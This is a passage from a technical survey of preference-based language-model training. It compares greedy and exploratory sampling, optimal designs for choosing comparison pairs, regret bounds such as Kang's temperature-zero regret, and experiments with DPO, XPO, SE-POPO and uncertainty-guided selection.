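2. With these centered features, find one G-optimal design over all combinations of prompt and response, and keep only the share it gives to each prompt.
3. To sample a pair, draw a prompt according to these shares, then draw two responses independently from that prompt's distribution.

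The worst-case variance is at most d², compared with d for an ordinary G-optimal design. Kim and colleagues leave open whether better prompt shares could reduce it to order d.

The learner then runs two rounds of DPO. In each round, half the pairs come from the current policy, starting with the reference policy, and half come from the fixed design. In the first round, the pairs from the design make the estimate reasonably accurate in every direction, so the new policy covers the target well. In the second round, the pairs from that policy make the estimate accurate in the directions where the target's features vary most.

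If the true rewards are bounded and the desired error ε is at most of order 1/d, each round needs about

d · R² / ε²

comparisons, where R limits the distance between the reference policy and the target. Neither coverage nor the smallest variance of the target's features appears in this number. Increasing R from 4 to 8 multiplies it by 4, but multiplies the worst-case batch threshold for purely on-policy DPO by about 3,000.

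The design also works in Xie and colleagues' two-response example, where the reference policy produces the better response, A, only once in 268,000 samples if β = 0.01. The design gives A and the other response, B, equal shares, so half the pairs drawn from it compare A with B. But the design can include A only if A is on the list of available responses. For a language model, that list usually comes from sampling the model, and A is just as rare in those samples.

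The design still helps because unlabeled samples cost much less than labels. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) recommends generating many responses to each prompt and labeling only a few well-chosen pairs. With β = 0.02, a pool of 2,000 samples has a 98% chance of containing A. With β = 0.01, reaching the same chance takes about a million samples, which may be affordable for one prompt but not for 100,000 prompts.

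### Designing for the final policy

A G-optimal design protects against the worst case, so it may spend comparisons on distinctions that hardly affect the final policy. For DPO with softmax policies, Han and colleagues show that the shortfall on the KL-regularized objective J is governed by

(1/n) · trace(V · M⁻¹),

where V is the covariance of the features under the optimal policy. This gives more weight to directions in which the optimal policy still varies. They prove an upper bound of this form for DPO once n is large enough, and a matching lower bound, up to constants, for any method that uses the same design.

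Suppose the reference policy includes an example in half of its responses and independently uses verse in half. An example adds 0.2 to the reward, verse adds nothing, and β = 0.1. The optimal policy includes an example in 88% of its responses and uses verse in 50%, so its use of verse varies more. If each pair differs in only one of the two features, the best design assigns 39% of the comparisons to examples and 61% to verse.

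The developer doesn't know the optimal policy in advance, so Han and colleagues calculate V from the reference policy instead. In this example, the substitution gives equal shares and increases the shortfall by about 5%. They prove that it increases the shortfall by at most a constant factor if the two policies are close enough, and that the increase becomes negligible as the distance shrinks. The guarantee is therefore weakest when training has to change the policy a lot.

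In their simulations, the design's shortfall was 4 to 44% lower than that of an earlier D-optimal method. Drawing pairs in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities did poorly.

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, have a different complaint about G- and D-optimal designs, which is that they consider only how uncertain a reward difference is. If the difference lies somewhere between 2 and 6, the learner already knows which response is better. Their greedy method instead picks the pair with the largest value of

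(margin of error) − |estimated reward difference|.

This favors pairs whose ranking is still uncertain. Suppose there are d pairs, each with its own feature, and the reward difference is a small ε for one pair and 1 for the rest. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a G-optimal method needs on the order of d/ε² comparisons to rank every pair correctly, while their method needs on the order of d + 1/ε². For ten pairs and ε = 0.1, these expressions equal 1,000 and 110. They also give a more elaborate algorithm whose label count adapts to the difficulty of the problem. The leading term of that count matches a lower bound up to logarithmic factors and a constant that depends on the largest reward difference.

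Whether this is the right target depends on what the reward model is for. When two responses differ by ε in reward, choosing the worse one loses only ε, so a developer who wants good responses has little reason to use 1/ε² comparisons to tell them apart. A KL-regularized policy also depends on the size of every reward difference, not just its sign. With β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 in that difference changes the odds between two responses by a factor of 2.7, whether or not they are nearly tied. Zhao and Jun reply that a reward model should rank all responses correctly, but they leave open how this affects the trained policy.

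### Choosing from what models already produce

The largest reported gain comes from a method that chooses pairs of responses but not prompts. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind samples 16 responses to each prompt from the current policy. An ensemble of 100 small networks on top of the reward model predicts which response would win in each of the 120 possible pairs, and the annotator sees the pair on which these predictions vary most. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the method matched offline RLHF with 200,000. The team also projects, by extrapolation, a thousandfold gain at a million comparisons.

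Part of the tenfold gain comes from updating the policy online, which also helped without the ensemble. The labels came from a larger reward model that follows Bradley-Terry exactly, so the experiment doesn't test how people would label the selected pairs.

Like SE-POPO's exploration bonus, this rule works with win probabilities instead of rewards, so it doesn't use comparisons to measure the exact size of a large reward gap.

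High uncertainty doesn't always produce good training data, however. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, generated responses with 30 open models and used several rules to choose one pair per prompt, with a language model as the judge. They trained a policy with DPO and, separately, a reward model on each dataset. The gains over the starting model, in percentage points, were:

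| Rule for choosing the pair | Policy benchmarks | Reward-model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain win probability | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Largest plausible quality gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |

Choosing the most uncertain pairs worked worse than choosing at random for DPO and about as well as random for the reward model. Melikidze and colleagues argue that a large quality gap between the two texts gives a clearer training signal. Training on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons selected for large gaps gave better policies than training on 60,000 random ones. The design theory treats a comparison only as evidence about reward, but DPO also trains the policy directly on the two texts, which may be why their quality matters so much.

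In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found no consistent gain in win rate from active selection in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their rule picks the prompts on which the policy's responses are most varied, then the response pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. Each cycle took about 20 times as long as with random selection. They tested only this rule, so the result doesn't count against optimal designs in general. A selection rule can also gain less when the candidates are similar, and all of theirs came from the current policy, whereas Melikidze and colleagues could choose from 30 models.

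### Features that change during training

All the uncertainty formulas assume that the features are known and fixed. When a developer trains the whole network, the features change, and a design computed at the start no longer measures the right directions. Features can also omit a distinction, such as the one between verse and prose. Two responses that differ only in that way have a feature difference of zero, so no design will select the pair.

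One reply is to freeze the network and train only its last layer. Zhao and Jun do this in their language-model experiments, partly because full training can distort features and partly because their guarantees then apply to the model they train. *Reviving The Classics* retrains the reward model after each batch before choosing the next pairs. The DeepMind team lets the network change and keeps retraining the ensemble on top of it. Asghari and colleagues leave modeling uncertainty deeper in the network to future work, since the members of their ensemble can differ only in how they use the features they receive. None of these methods will reliably detect a distinction that the network doesn't represent.

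### Pairs that are hard to judge

Near-ties are informative under the Bradley-Terry model, which accounts for annotators splitting evenly on them but not for annotators paying less attention when a choice is difficult. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* calculates that, for the same feature difference, a tied pair judged at half attention is less informative than one judged at full attention with any reward gap up to about 2.6.

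This objection applies most strongly to rules that select near-ties, such as Zhao and Jun's. A G-optimal design favors pairs with large feature differences, which may be easy to tell apart. The same is true of some pairs that the DeepMind ensemble selects. For a prompt about the sentiment of a comment, the pair it rated most informative was "positive" against "Neutral", and the least informative was "Positive." against "Positive sentiment." For responses too complex for a person to judge unaided, Asghari and colleagues suggest that an AI system could explain why one response is better and a person could check the explanation, but they haven't tested this.

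### The cost of the search

With 200,000 prompts and 16 responses to each, there are 24 million possible pairs. For a finite list, developers can compute an approximate design with the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which repeatedly shifts weight to the pair with the largest variance. But Kim and colleagues' method also requires a separate design for every prompt, and they leave open how to avoid this.

Nobody can list every possible response, but *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) cites a result by Hazan and Karnin that doesn't require a list. The result assumes a routine that finds the best option for any given set of weights. With d features, about d² log d calls to this routine give a design whose worst-case variance is within a factor of order √d of the optimum. Ten features require about 230 calls, but 4,000 require more than 100 million.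 For a language model, each call would also mean finding the best possible text for an arbitrary reward function, which is as hard as the original problem.

In practice, developers search a pool of sampled responses. The search is worthwhile if labels cost much more than computing time, as they do when the annotators are doctors. It is harder to justify when another language model supplies the labels at very little cost.

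## Where the positions part

The theorems for and against greedy sampling are consistent with each other. Their conclusions differ because they use different measures of regret and different assumptions about the strength of the KL penalty, the reference policy and the annotators' preferences.

### The same exponential from both sides

Xie and colleagues prove that a greedy learner can stay stuck for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds. Wu and colleagues prove that its regret is at most about exp(1/β) · log T. For β = 0.02, the first expression is 259 rounds and the factor exp(1/β) in the second is 5 · 10²¹. Neither theorem determines how a greedy learner will do in the enormous range between these bounds.

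Changing the numbers in Xie and colleagues' example closes most of this gap. Suppose response A has reward 1, response B has reward 0, and the reference policy produces A with probability exp(−1/(2β)). For β = 0.02, that is about once in 72 billion samples. The optimal policy still scores about 1/2 higher than the reference policy on the objective J. But a learner that starts from the reference policy and breaks ties in that policy's favor has a 37% chance of not seeing A in the first 36 billion rounds.

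If A is rarer still, with probability exp(−1/β), the optimal policy chooses A half the time. The stuck learner then loses about 0.69β per round for ½ · exp(1/β) rounds. With β = 0.1, that is about 0.07 per round for 11,000 rounds. The exponent now matches the one in the upper bound, and the example satisfies all of Wu and colleagues' assumptions. A better analysis of their algorithm therefore cannot remove the exponential factor without a further assumption.

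One such assumption is feature diversity, which Lee and colleagues use to avoid the factor. They acknowledge that Wu and colleagues' open problem did not include this assumption.

The two sides never disagreed much about strong penalties. Xie and colleagues wrote in 2024 that tighter bounds should be possible when β is large. The log T result is useful in that same case.

### How large the factor is

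A learner that loses 1 unit in every round has regret T, so the logarithmic bound is informative only once it falls below T. Many optimistic methods guarantee regret of order √T, which is a harder standard to beat. Leaving out all factors except exp(1/β), the comparison is as follows:

| β | exp(1/β) | exp(1/β) · log T falls below T after | It falls below √T after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | The first few rounds | 210 rounds |
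| 0.2 | 148 | 1,000 rounds | 5 million rounds |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 280,000 rounds | 340 billion rounds |
| 0.02 | 5 · 10²¹ | 3 · 10²³ rounds | 3 · 10⁴⁷ rounds |

The omitted factors increase the number of rounds needed before the bound falls below T. With the smaller constant derived earlier, an eluder dimension of 10, a million candidate reward functions and a 99% guarantee, this takes about 8,000 rounds for β = 1 and about 940 million for β = 0.1. An ordinary annotation project could complete 8,000 rounds but not 940 million.

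Developers have often used β values near the bottom of the table. Li and Yan report that InstructGPT used 0.01 to 0.02 in 2022, and Kim and colleagues gave 0.01 to 0.1 as the usual range in 2026. The simulations that support greedy sampling use larger values, between 1/3 and 1.

But the effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. Dividing both β and all the rewards used in policy training by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged. The factor is exp(R_max/β), so β = 1 with a reward range of 5 gives the same 148 as β = 0.2 with a range of 1. The Bradley-Terry model does fix a unit, because a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of winning. In those units, β = 0.02 gives a factor of 148 only if the rewards differ by at most 0.1, in which case the best response would beat the worst just 52.5% of the time.

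A developer can avoid the problem of scale by measuring how far training moves the policy. Xie and colleagues express this distance as a limit on log(π(response) / π_ref(response)), and they point out that developers can measure and control it. A ratio of 150 puts a project near the second row of the table, whatever its β. But the measurement has to cover the policy the developer wants to reach, because a learner stuck at the reference policy has a ratio of 1.

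### Polishing and discovery

The exponential factor matters only if good responses are rare under the reference policy. If a response's reward is g units higher than usual, the gain outweighs the KL penalty only if the response's reference probability is at least about exp(−g/β). If the reference policy supplies one response in each of n comparisons, annotators will probably see this response if its reference probability is well above 1/n.

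So when n is much larger than exp(g/β), the annotators see every response worth finding. For an advantage of 1 and 100,000 comparisons, the rarest response worth finding would appear about 670 times with β = 0.2 and about 5 times with β = 0.1. With β = 0.02, responses as rare as 1 in 5 · 10²¹ could improve the policy, but most of those rarer than 1 in 100,000 would never appear.

This is the difference between making an existing behavior more frequent and finding a new one. A model that explains the tides clearly in one reply out of five only has to do so more often, but a model that has almost never written a correct proof has to find one first. When a reward model generalizes well, the relevant probability is the chance of producing that kind of response, not a particular wording.

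Each theorem settles this question through an assumption:

- Wu and colleagues fix β and bound the rewards, which limits how rare a useful response can be.
- Xie and colleagues choose a reference policy under which the best response is rare but still worth its KL penalty.
- Kim and colleagues require a first batch large enough to find what the reference policy rarely produces.
- Lee and colleagues assume that the learner already has a policy with varied responses.

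Li and Yan assume instead that the reference policy roughly follows human preferences, with κ measuring how far it departs from them. They consider this reasonable because developers have already fine-tuned the reference policy on human demonstrations. That is a good argument for polite and well-organized answers, which demonstrations contain, but a weaker one for the responses Xie and colleagues care about, which no demonstrator could have written.

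Li and Yan's first example shows that good coverage from the reference policy doesn't help every learner. A developer whose model already gives good responses may therefore do better with greedy sampling that pairs each response with one from the reference policy than with an optimistic method that draws both responses from the current policy.

### What regret leaves out

Strong regularization makes greedy sampling easier partly by lowering the standard for success. In the earlier example with β = 1 and a reward difference of 1, the optimal regularized policy raises the probability of the better response from 1% to only 2.7%. A learner that matches this policy has no KL-regularized regret, but its average reward is 0.97 below the best possible.

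This is acceptable if the penalty reflects something the developer values, such as keeping the model's general abilities. If the penalty is there only to stabilize training, the developer cares about plain reward, and the greedy guarantee for plain reward is very weak.

A second choice is which policies' responses count toward regret. Lee and colleagues define one regret for the first policy alone and another for both policies in the pair. Their guarantee for greedy sampling covers only the first definition, while their guarantee for explore-then-commit covers both. The first definition suits comparisons from paid annotators, who don't mind reading poor responses. If the comparisons come from users of a live product, poor responses from the second policy matter too.

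### Judging only the top-ranked response

Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods*, argues that KL-regularized regret makes greedy methods look worse than they are. The proposed alternative, temperature-zero regret, counts only the response that the current reward estimate ranks first. In each round, the learner loses

r(best response) − r(top-ranked response),

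averaged over prompts. The responses it shows to annotators cost nothing. Kang proves that for greedy online RLHF and online DPO, the total of these losses stays below a fixed number however many rounds there are.

The theorem has two main conditions beyond a correct preference model. First, the class of reward functions must be compact, which means roughly that a finite number of candidates can approximate the whole class to any desired accuracy. Linear rewards with bounded weights and features meet this condition. Second, under every candidate reward function and for almost every prompt, the best response must beat the second-best by at least a fixed amount Δ.

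Under these conditions, the candidates differ in only finitely many ways over which response is best. A candidate that picks a wrong response therefore loses at least some fixed amount on average. It must also predict the annotators' choices measurably worse than the true reward does on responses drawn from the reference policy. Because the KL penalty keeps the learner sampling every response with some probability, part of this gap remains on the data it collects. The chance that a wrong candidate still fits best after t rounds therefore falls exponentially in t, so the sum of these chances over all rounds is finite.

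In ordinary bandits, a gap usually gives regret of order log T. The bound here is constant because the learner keeps trying other responses, and those trials don't count toward its regret.

### The constant in the constant bound

The number of rounds before the exponential decline takes hold is proportional to 1/c, where

c = γ² / (128 · (log K + 2B)²).

K is the number of responses in each query, and B bounds the size of the rewards once their average under the reference policy is set to zero. γ measures how much worse a wrong candidate must fit the learner's data. Each response in the query can be exp(2B/β) times rarer than under the reference policy, so

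γ = exp(−2KB/β) · γ₀,

where γ₀ is the same disadvantage on data from the reference policy. Squaring γ gives 1/c a factor of exp(4KB/β). The factor is easy to miss because Kang uses the letter β for exp(2B/β) itself.

With two responses per query and B = 1/2, the factor is exp(4/β), which is about 55 for β = 1, 485 million for β = 0.2 and 2 · 10¹⁷ for β = 0.1. For a finite class, a likelihood argument like the one Wu and colleagues use would only halve the exponent.

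A small example shows that the regret itself can be very large, so the problem isn't only a loose proof. Let β = 0.02, and let the reference policy produce A once in 518 samples and otherwise B, as in Xie and colleagues' example. The learner considers two reward functions. In the true one, A is better by 1/2, and in the other, B is better by 1/2. The first comparison is almost certainly between B and itself, which leaves the two reward functions tied. If the learner then picks the false one, its next policy produces A once in 37 trillion samples. The learner draws both responses from this policy, so it ranks B first for about 19 trillion rounds. Its regret is bounded but reaches roughly 9 trillion.

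A would appear after about 518 rounds if the reference policy were the comparison partner. A learner that drew every response from the reference policy would satisfy Kang's theorem without the exponential factor. The theorem therefore shows that greedy sampling eventually collects enough data to find the best response, but not that it collects better data than sampling from the reference policy would.

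Kang also repeats the simulation of Wu and colleagues. Over 50 runs of 200 rounds each, the temperature-zero regret levels off after about 100 rounds. It ends at an average of 7.5 for β = 1, 5.9 for β = 1/2 and 5.5 for β = 1/3. The measured regret, if anything, falls as the penalty weakens, even though the theorem's bound grows quickly.

The likely reason is that the simulation keeps Wu and colleagues' uniform reference partner, so no response can become rare, while the theorem assumes every response comes from the current policy. The main test problem also has an unusually clear winner. Kang's program tried 47 random problems before finding one with a gap of at least 0.2 on all 20,000 test prompts. Regret also levels off on a problem with a gap of 0.02, though it can take longer. Kang reports no experiments with language models.

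### Ranking responses and sampling from a policy

Kang concludes that, after finitely many rounds, the remaining log T regret comes entirely from the randomness of the KL-regularized policy. This isn't quite right, because the optimal policy that regret is measured against is just as random, so a learner with exact reward estimates has no KL-regularized regret.

The remaining regret comes from errors in the size of reward differences. Suppose response A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the learner estimates the difference as 0.8, and β = 1. If the reference policy produces both equally often, the learner gives A 69% of the time instead of 73%. It ranks the responses correctly, so its temperature-zero regret is zero, but it still loses 0.004 on J. More comparisons reduce this loss, and the total grows as log T.

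Which criterion a developer should use depends on the deployment. A chatbot that samples each reply from the trained policy needs accurate probabilities, so KL-regularized regret is closer to what its users experience. Temperature-zero regret suits a system that generates several candidates and returns the one with the highest estimated reward. The match is still imperfect, because Kang's criterion takes the best of all responses the reference policy could produce, which for a language model means nearly every possible text.

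Setting a language model's sampling temperature to zero doesn't produce this response either, because that setting favors probable text, while Kang's criterion selects the response with the highest estimated reward. For online DPO, that is the response whose probability has risen by the largest factor relative to the reference policy. In the example where the better response's probability rises from 1% to 2.7%, that response ranks first, but the alternative is still more probable.

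Choosing the highest estimated reward also gives up the KL penalty's protection against errors in the reward model. Kang's conditions rule out lasting errors, but a real reward model can overrate strange texts that nobody has compared.

The gap condition is also hard to meet for text. Two explanations of the tides that differ by one comma have almost the same reward, so Δ is close to zero. Kang answers that developers can treat imperceptibly different responses as tied. This is sensible because confusing them barely changes the reward, but the theorem doesn't cover such ties.

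### If the preference model is wrong

All the positive results assume realizability. Wu et al. and Kang assume that the learner's class contains the true reward function, while Xie et al. assume that it contains the optimal policy.

A lasting error in the rewards affects the two kinds of regret differently. With KL regularization, it adds a loss of about the square of the error in every round, so regret eventually grows in proportion to T. Without it, the top-ranked response stays the same as long as every reward error is less than half the gap between the two highest rewards. Once an error changes the top choice, though, the learner loses at least that gap on that prompt in every round.

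Noise can also violate the Bradley-Terry model. Suppose A, B and C have rewards 8, 4 and 0, and annotators click at random 2% of the time. A then beats C 99.0% of the time, and B beats C 97.2% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, these rates correspond to reward gaps of 4.6 and 3.6. A learner that uses only C as the partner therefore estimates that A is better than B by 1, while comparing A and B directly gives a gap of 3.6, much closer to the true 4. No reward function fits all three win rates, and more data from the same pairs won't help. The choice of partner affects what the learner converges to, as well as how fast, which strengthens Li and Yan's case for updating the partner.

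Cyclic preferences are a more basic problem because they can leave no best response, and temperature-zero regret then has no meaning. Kang leaves such preferences to future work. The guarantees of Xie et al. and of Li and Yan also assume a reward function, while Wu et al. and Lee et al. cover cycles.

### The main bounds

The table leaves out ordinary constants and most logarithms. "Shortfall" refers to a single policy, and "regret" to the total over all rounds.

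| Result | Responses come from | Main assumption | What it measures | Dependence on T | Hidden factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO can fail (Xie and colleagues) | Current policy | Best response has reference probability exp(−1/(8β)) | Shortfall on J | At least 1/8 for ½ · exp(1/(8β)) rounds | None |
| VPO can fail (Li and Yan) | Current policy | Calibration policy favors the best response | Shortfall on J | At least 1/2 until round ½ · exp(R_max/β) | None |
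| XPO (Xie and colleagues) | Current and reference policies | Low coverability | Shortfall of the best policy found, on J | 1/√T | exp(2R_max), √C_cov |
| Greedy sampling (Wu and colleagues) | Current and reference policies | Rewards between 0 and 1 | Regret on J | log T | exp(1/β), eluder dimension |
| Greedy sampling (Lee and colleagues) | Current and exploration policies | Feature diversity | Regret against the toughest opponent | (log T)² | d⁴/(β · C_min) |
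| On-policy DPO (Kim and colleagues) | Current policy | Linear softmax policies, large first batch | Distance from the target policy | Falls exponentially to a floor set by batch size | Coverage, in the first batch |
| Successive policies (Li and Yan) | Current and previous policies | No prompts, reference policy roughly follows preferences | Regret on J | T^((β+1)/(β+2)) | κ^β, powers of R_max and the number of responses |
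| SE-POPO (Chen and colleagues) | Current policy and a partner updated in stages | Win probabilities linear in features | Shortfall of the final policy, in reward | 1/√T | Powers of R_max, √d |
| Greedy sampling (Kang) | Current policy | Fixed gap between best and second-best | Regret of the top-ranked response | Constant | exp(4KB/β), 1/γ₀² |

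## What experiments with language models show

The measured differences between greedy and exploratory learners are often small, although the proven bounds allow very large ones. Chen and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with iterative DPO, which has no exploration bonus, and with XPO and SE-POPO, which each have one. Each method ran for three rounds on prompts from the public UltraFeedback collection. A separate 8-billion-parameter reward model took the place of the annotator.

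### A lead of one point

After the third round, the results were:

| Method | Win rate, held-out prompts | Average reward, held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Average response length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | −2.33 | 36.1 | 8.28 | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | −2.09 | 38.2 | 8.21 | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | −2.03 | 40.1 | 8.39 | 2,358 |

The reward model that labeled the training pairs also evaluated responses to the held-out prompts. AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench are public benchmarks that use a GPT-4 model as the judge, and the length-controlled score corrects for that judge's bias toward longer responses.

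SE-POPO scores best on every measure, but it leads iterative DPO by only 1 percentage point on held-out prompts. Iterative DPO gained 5.8 points between the second and third rounds, so at that pace it would have caught up after about a sixth of another round.

The lead is widest on AlpacaEval 2, at 4 points, but Chen and colleagues argue that such benchmarks offer little insight into how well a method works, because the judge's preferences differ from those of the labeller used in training. On the nine academic tasks they also tested, SE-POPO did best on four, iterative DPO on three and XPO on two.

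They report a single score for each method, without error bars. Xie and colleagues, who ran similar experiments, warn that a different random seed can change win rates on chat benchmarks by as much as 3 to 4 points.

The exploratory methods also produced responses that were 4 to 5% longer. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the bonus, which lowers the probability of past partner responses and so encourages longer text. They expect the part of SE-POPO's bonus that they left out to have the opposite effect. Unlike the AlpacaEval score, the held-out win rate doesn't correct for length, so if the reward model favors longer responses, length could account for some of the 1-point lead.

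### XPO's own test

Xie and colleagues had earlier compared XPO with iterative DPO, also on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model over three rounds. They used about 20,000 prompts per round and a different 8-billion-parameter model as the labeller. XPO scored 29.4 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3 for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, it scored 27.2 against 24.9.

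Both leads are within the variation between seeds that Xie and colleagues describe, but XPO leads on AlpacaEval 2 by about 2 points in both papers, which makes a small real advantage more plausible than either result alone would.

Xie and colleagues also tested data efficiency by comparing XPO with a public model from an earlier project. That project generated eight responses to each prompt and trained on the best and the worst, while XPO generated only two. XPO scored lower on AlpacaEval 2 (29.4 against 31.7) and higher on Arena-Hard (27.2 against 23.1), so it did about as well with a quarter of the responses. But iterative DPO, which also generated two responses per prompt, beat the earlier model on Arena-Hard too, so at least part of the gain in data efficiency doesn't depend on the exploration bonus.

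The clearest difference was on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems. Iterative DPO's score fell from 77.8% after the first round to 72.9% after the third, slightly below the starting model's. XPO's fell only from 76.6% to 76.0%.

With only three rounds, exploration has few chances to help. Every method draws its first-round pairs from the same starting model, so the bonus can only affect which responses the labeller sees in the second and third rounds. Xie and colleagues also set the bonus to zero for the last policy update, and they drew both responses from the current policy, which the main version of XPO does not do. The experiment therefore tests whether a bonus improves online DPO when it already works well, not whether XPO can help a learner that is stuck.

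### Current policy or reference policy as the partner

Chen and colleagues also tested the comparison partner separately from the bonus. They ran iterative DPO with both responses from the current policy, and again with the second response from the reference policy. The printed results are:

| Second response from | Win rate, round 2 | Win rate, round 3 | Average reward, round 2 | Average reward, round 3 |
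|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current policy | 86.95% | 91.24% | −3.35 | −2.63 |
| Reference policy | 86.83% | 89.44% | −4.09 | −0.02 |

The win rates are against the starting model. The round 3 rewards contradict the accompanying text, which describes a marked change for the current-policy partner and little change for the reference partner, so the two numbers have probably been swapped. In the main experiment, the average reward on the AlpacaEval prompts for iterative DPO with both responses from the current policy rose from −3.34 in round 2 to −0.02.

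With the numbers swapped back, the current-policy partner leads by 2.6 units of reward in round 3, but by only 1.8 points in win rate. This fits the argument that a weak opponent hides differences between strong responses. The lead is also evidence against the reference partner in Wu and colleagues' greedy algorithm, at least for DPO with only three rounds.

However, the paper goes too far in concluding that the reference partner stops the model from improving further. Even with the corrected numbers, that model's reward rose by about 1.5 between rounds 2 and 3, and its win rate rose by 2.6 points. The test also doesn't check whether a reference partner can bring back a good response that the current policy has dropped, which is the main reason for keeping one.

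The result may seem to conflict with Melikidze and colleagues' finding that pairs with a large quality gap make the best training data. The difference may arise because they could choose a strong winner from 30 models, whereas a weak partner widens the gap without making the winner any better.

### On-policy and off-policy training

Kim and colleagues tested a different claim, that pairs from the current policy are better than pairs from a fixed one. They first trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with β set to 0.1. A reward model with 6.9 billion parameters chose the preferred summary in each pair. On-policy DPO used newly generated and labeled pairs in each of five rounds, while the off-policy baseline made five passes over the pairs from the first round. GPT-5 mini judged the results, and on-policy DPO did much better on average over five runs. The baseline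 stopped improving early and then got worse.

They then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model that Meta had already tuned to follow instructions, on general chat. The starting model scored 32.0 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. The final scores were:

| Method | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, three passes or rounds | 41.3 | 45.4 |
| Preference distillation, three passes or rounds | 36.5 | 44.0 |
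| REBEL, five passes or rounds | 33.9 | 42.9 |

Preference distillation is a form of reward distillation that trains the policy to match the win probabilities the reward model predicts.

On-policy training does better in every row. But in the summarization experiment, the on-policy learner also received five times as many labels, because the baseline kept reusing the first batch. The comparison therefore can't separate the benefit of better coverage from that of more data. A cleaner test would give the baseline new pairs from the starting model in every round, which is the case Kim and colleagues' lower bound describes.

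REBEL's on-policy score peaked at 43.8 in the third round and then declined, as Kim and colleagues predicted. Their corrected version, which subtracts some of the reward already applied, kept improving and reached 44.1. The two differ by only about a point, so the result is weak support for the prediction.

None of these methods adds an exploration bonus. The results support collecting new comparisons during training, which advocates of greedy sampling and of deliberate exploration both recommend.

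### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

The largest gains come from using uncertainty to choose among responses the model has already generated. In *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) kept the language model, Google's small Gemini Nano, fixed and trained only a reward model. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses and an algorithm picked two to compare. A reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro supplied the labels. At test time, the system returned whichever of 100 new responses its learned reward model scored highest.

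They compared four ways of picking the pair:

- **Passive sampling** takes two responses straight from the language model.
- **Boltzmann exploration** favors responses with a high estimated reward and ignores uncertainty.
- **Infomax** uses an ensemble of ten small networks and picks the pair whose predicted win probability varies most between them.
- **Double Thompson sampling** picks two members of the same ensemble at random and compares the favorite response of one with the favorite of the other.

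Double Thompson sampling did best. It needed only about a tenth as many comparisons to match what passive sampling achieved with 30,000.

The tenfold gain is over passive sampling, not greedy sampling. Passive sampling here always draws from the original model, so it resembles offline collection. Boltzmann exploration is much closer to greedy sampling, especially at the low temperatures where it worked best, because it then nearly always picks the top-rated responses. It was the best method without uncertainty estimates, but it still fell well short of double Thompson sampling.

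On one prompt, the simulated annotator preferred one response to another 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 comparisons across all prompts, double Thompson sampling ranked the two responses correctly, but Boltzmann exploration, the greedier method, ranked them in reverse. Boltzmann exploration had no measure of uncertainty that would lead it to try the neglected response again. This is a milder version of the two-option example in which a greedy learner gets stuck, since the worse response here earns only about 0.3 units less reward.

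Asghari and colleagues, an overlapping team, later trained the language model as well. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, 200,000 training prompts and labels from a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They compared four methods:

- **Offline RLHF** collects every pair from the starting model.
- **Periodic RLHF** trains a new reward model and policy after every 25,600 comparisons.
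- **Online RLHF** updates both models after every 64 comparisons and shows the labeller a random pair from 16 current responses.
- **Information-directed exploration** works like online RLHF, but uses the infomax rule to choose the pair.

The tenfold gain described earlier is the difference between information-directed exploration and offline RLHF. It reflects several changes, including online updating, with about 300 updates in the first 20,000 comparisons, and an "affirmative nudge," a small positive number added to every training signal. Without the nudge, the performance of online RLHF collapsed partway through training. Lowering the learning rate prevented the collapse but also reduced performance.

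The comparison between online RLHF and information-directed exploration comes closest to isolating the value of using uncertainty. Asghari and colleagues attribute "enormous gains" to both online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration, but they don't calculate how much of the tenfold gain comes from each. The projected thousandfold gain is much less certain because it extends the offline curve from 200,000 comparisons to a billion. Under the formula they fit, the gain grows without limit if one curve is even slightly steeper than the other.

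In the earlier experiment, infomax, the rule behind these results, learned quickly at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it used comparisons on responses already known to be poor. This may matter less in the newer system, because the 16 candidates come from a policy that keeps improving and so produces fewer poor responses. But Asghari and colleagues don't report results for double Thompson sampling, which might have worked even better.

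The gains also seem to depend on having a separate reward model. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy directly from comparisons but couldn't get competitive results. This may help explain why some of the selection rules described earlier did no better with DPO than random choice.

Neither Google experiment tests the logarithmic regret guarantee for greedy sampling. The first never trains the policy. The guarantee requires a fixed reference policy, but the second experiment penalizes departures from a moving average of recent policies, so the policy can drift far from the starting model.

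These experiments also provide little evidence about discovering rare responses, because in both, the labeller sees only responses that the model generated without an exploration bonus.

### Earlier evidence from simulated robots

Researchers studied the same question in control tasks before language models became the main application. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark in which simulated teachers compare short clips of a robot's behavior. The tasks include walking on two or four legs, pressing a button and sweeping an object into a target. On the four-legged walking task, choosing the clips whose comparison was most uncertain worked better than choosing at random, but choosing clips to cover the available behaviors as widely as possible did not.

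Coverage may still matter. Before asking for any comparisons, the learner in these tests practiced reaching as many different states as it could, because a robot that moves at random produces clips that are much alike. The candidate clips were therefore already varied, and a selection rule can't add behaviors the robot has never tried.

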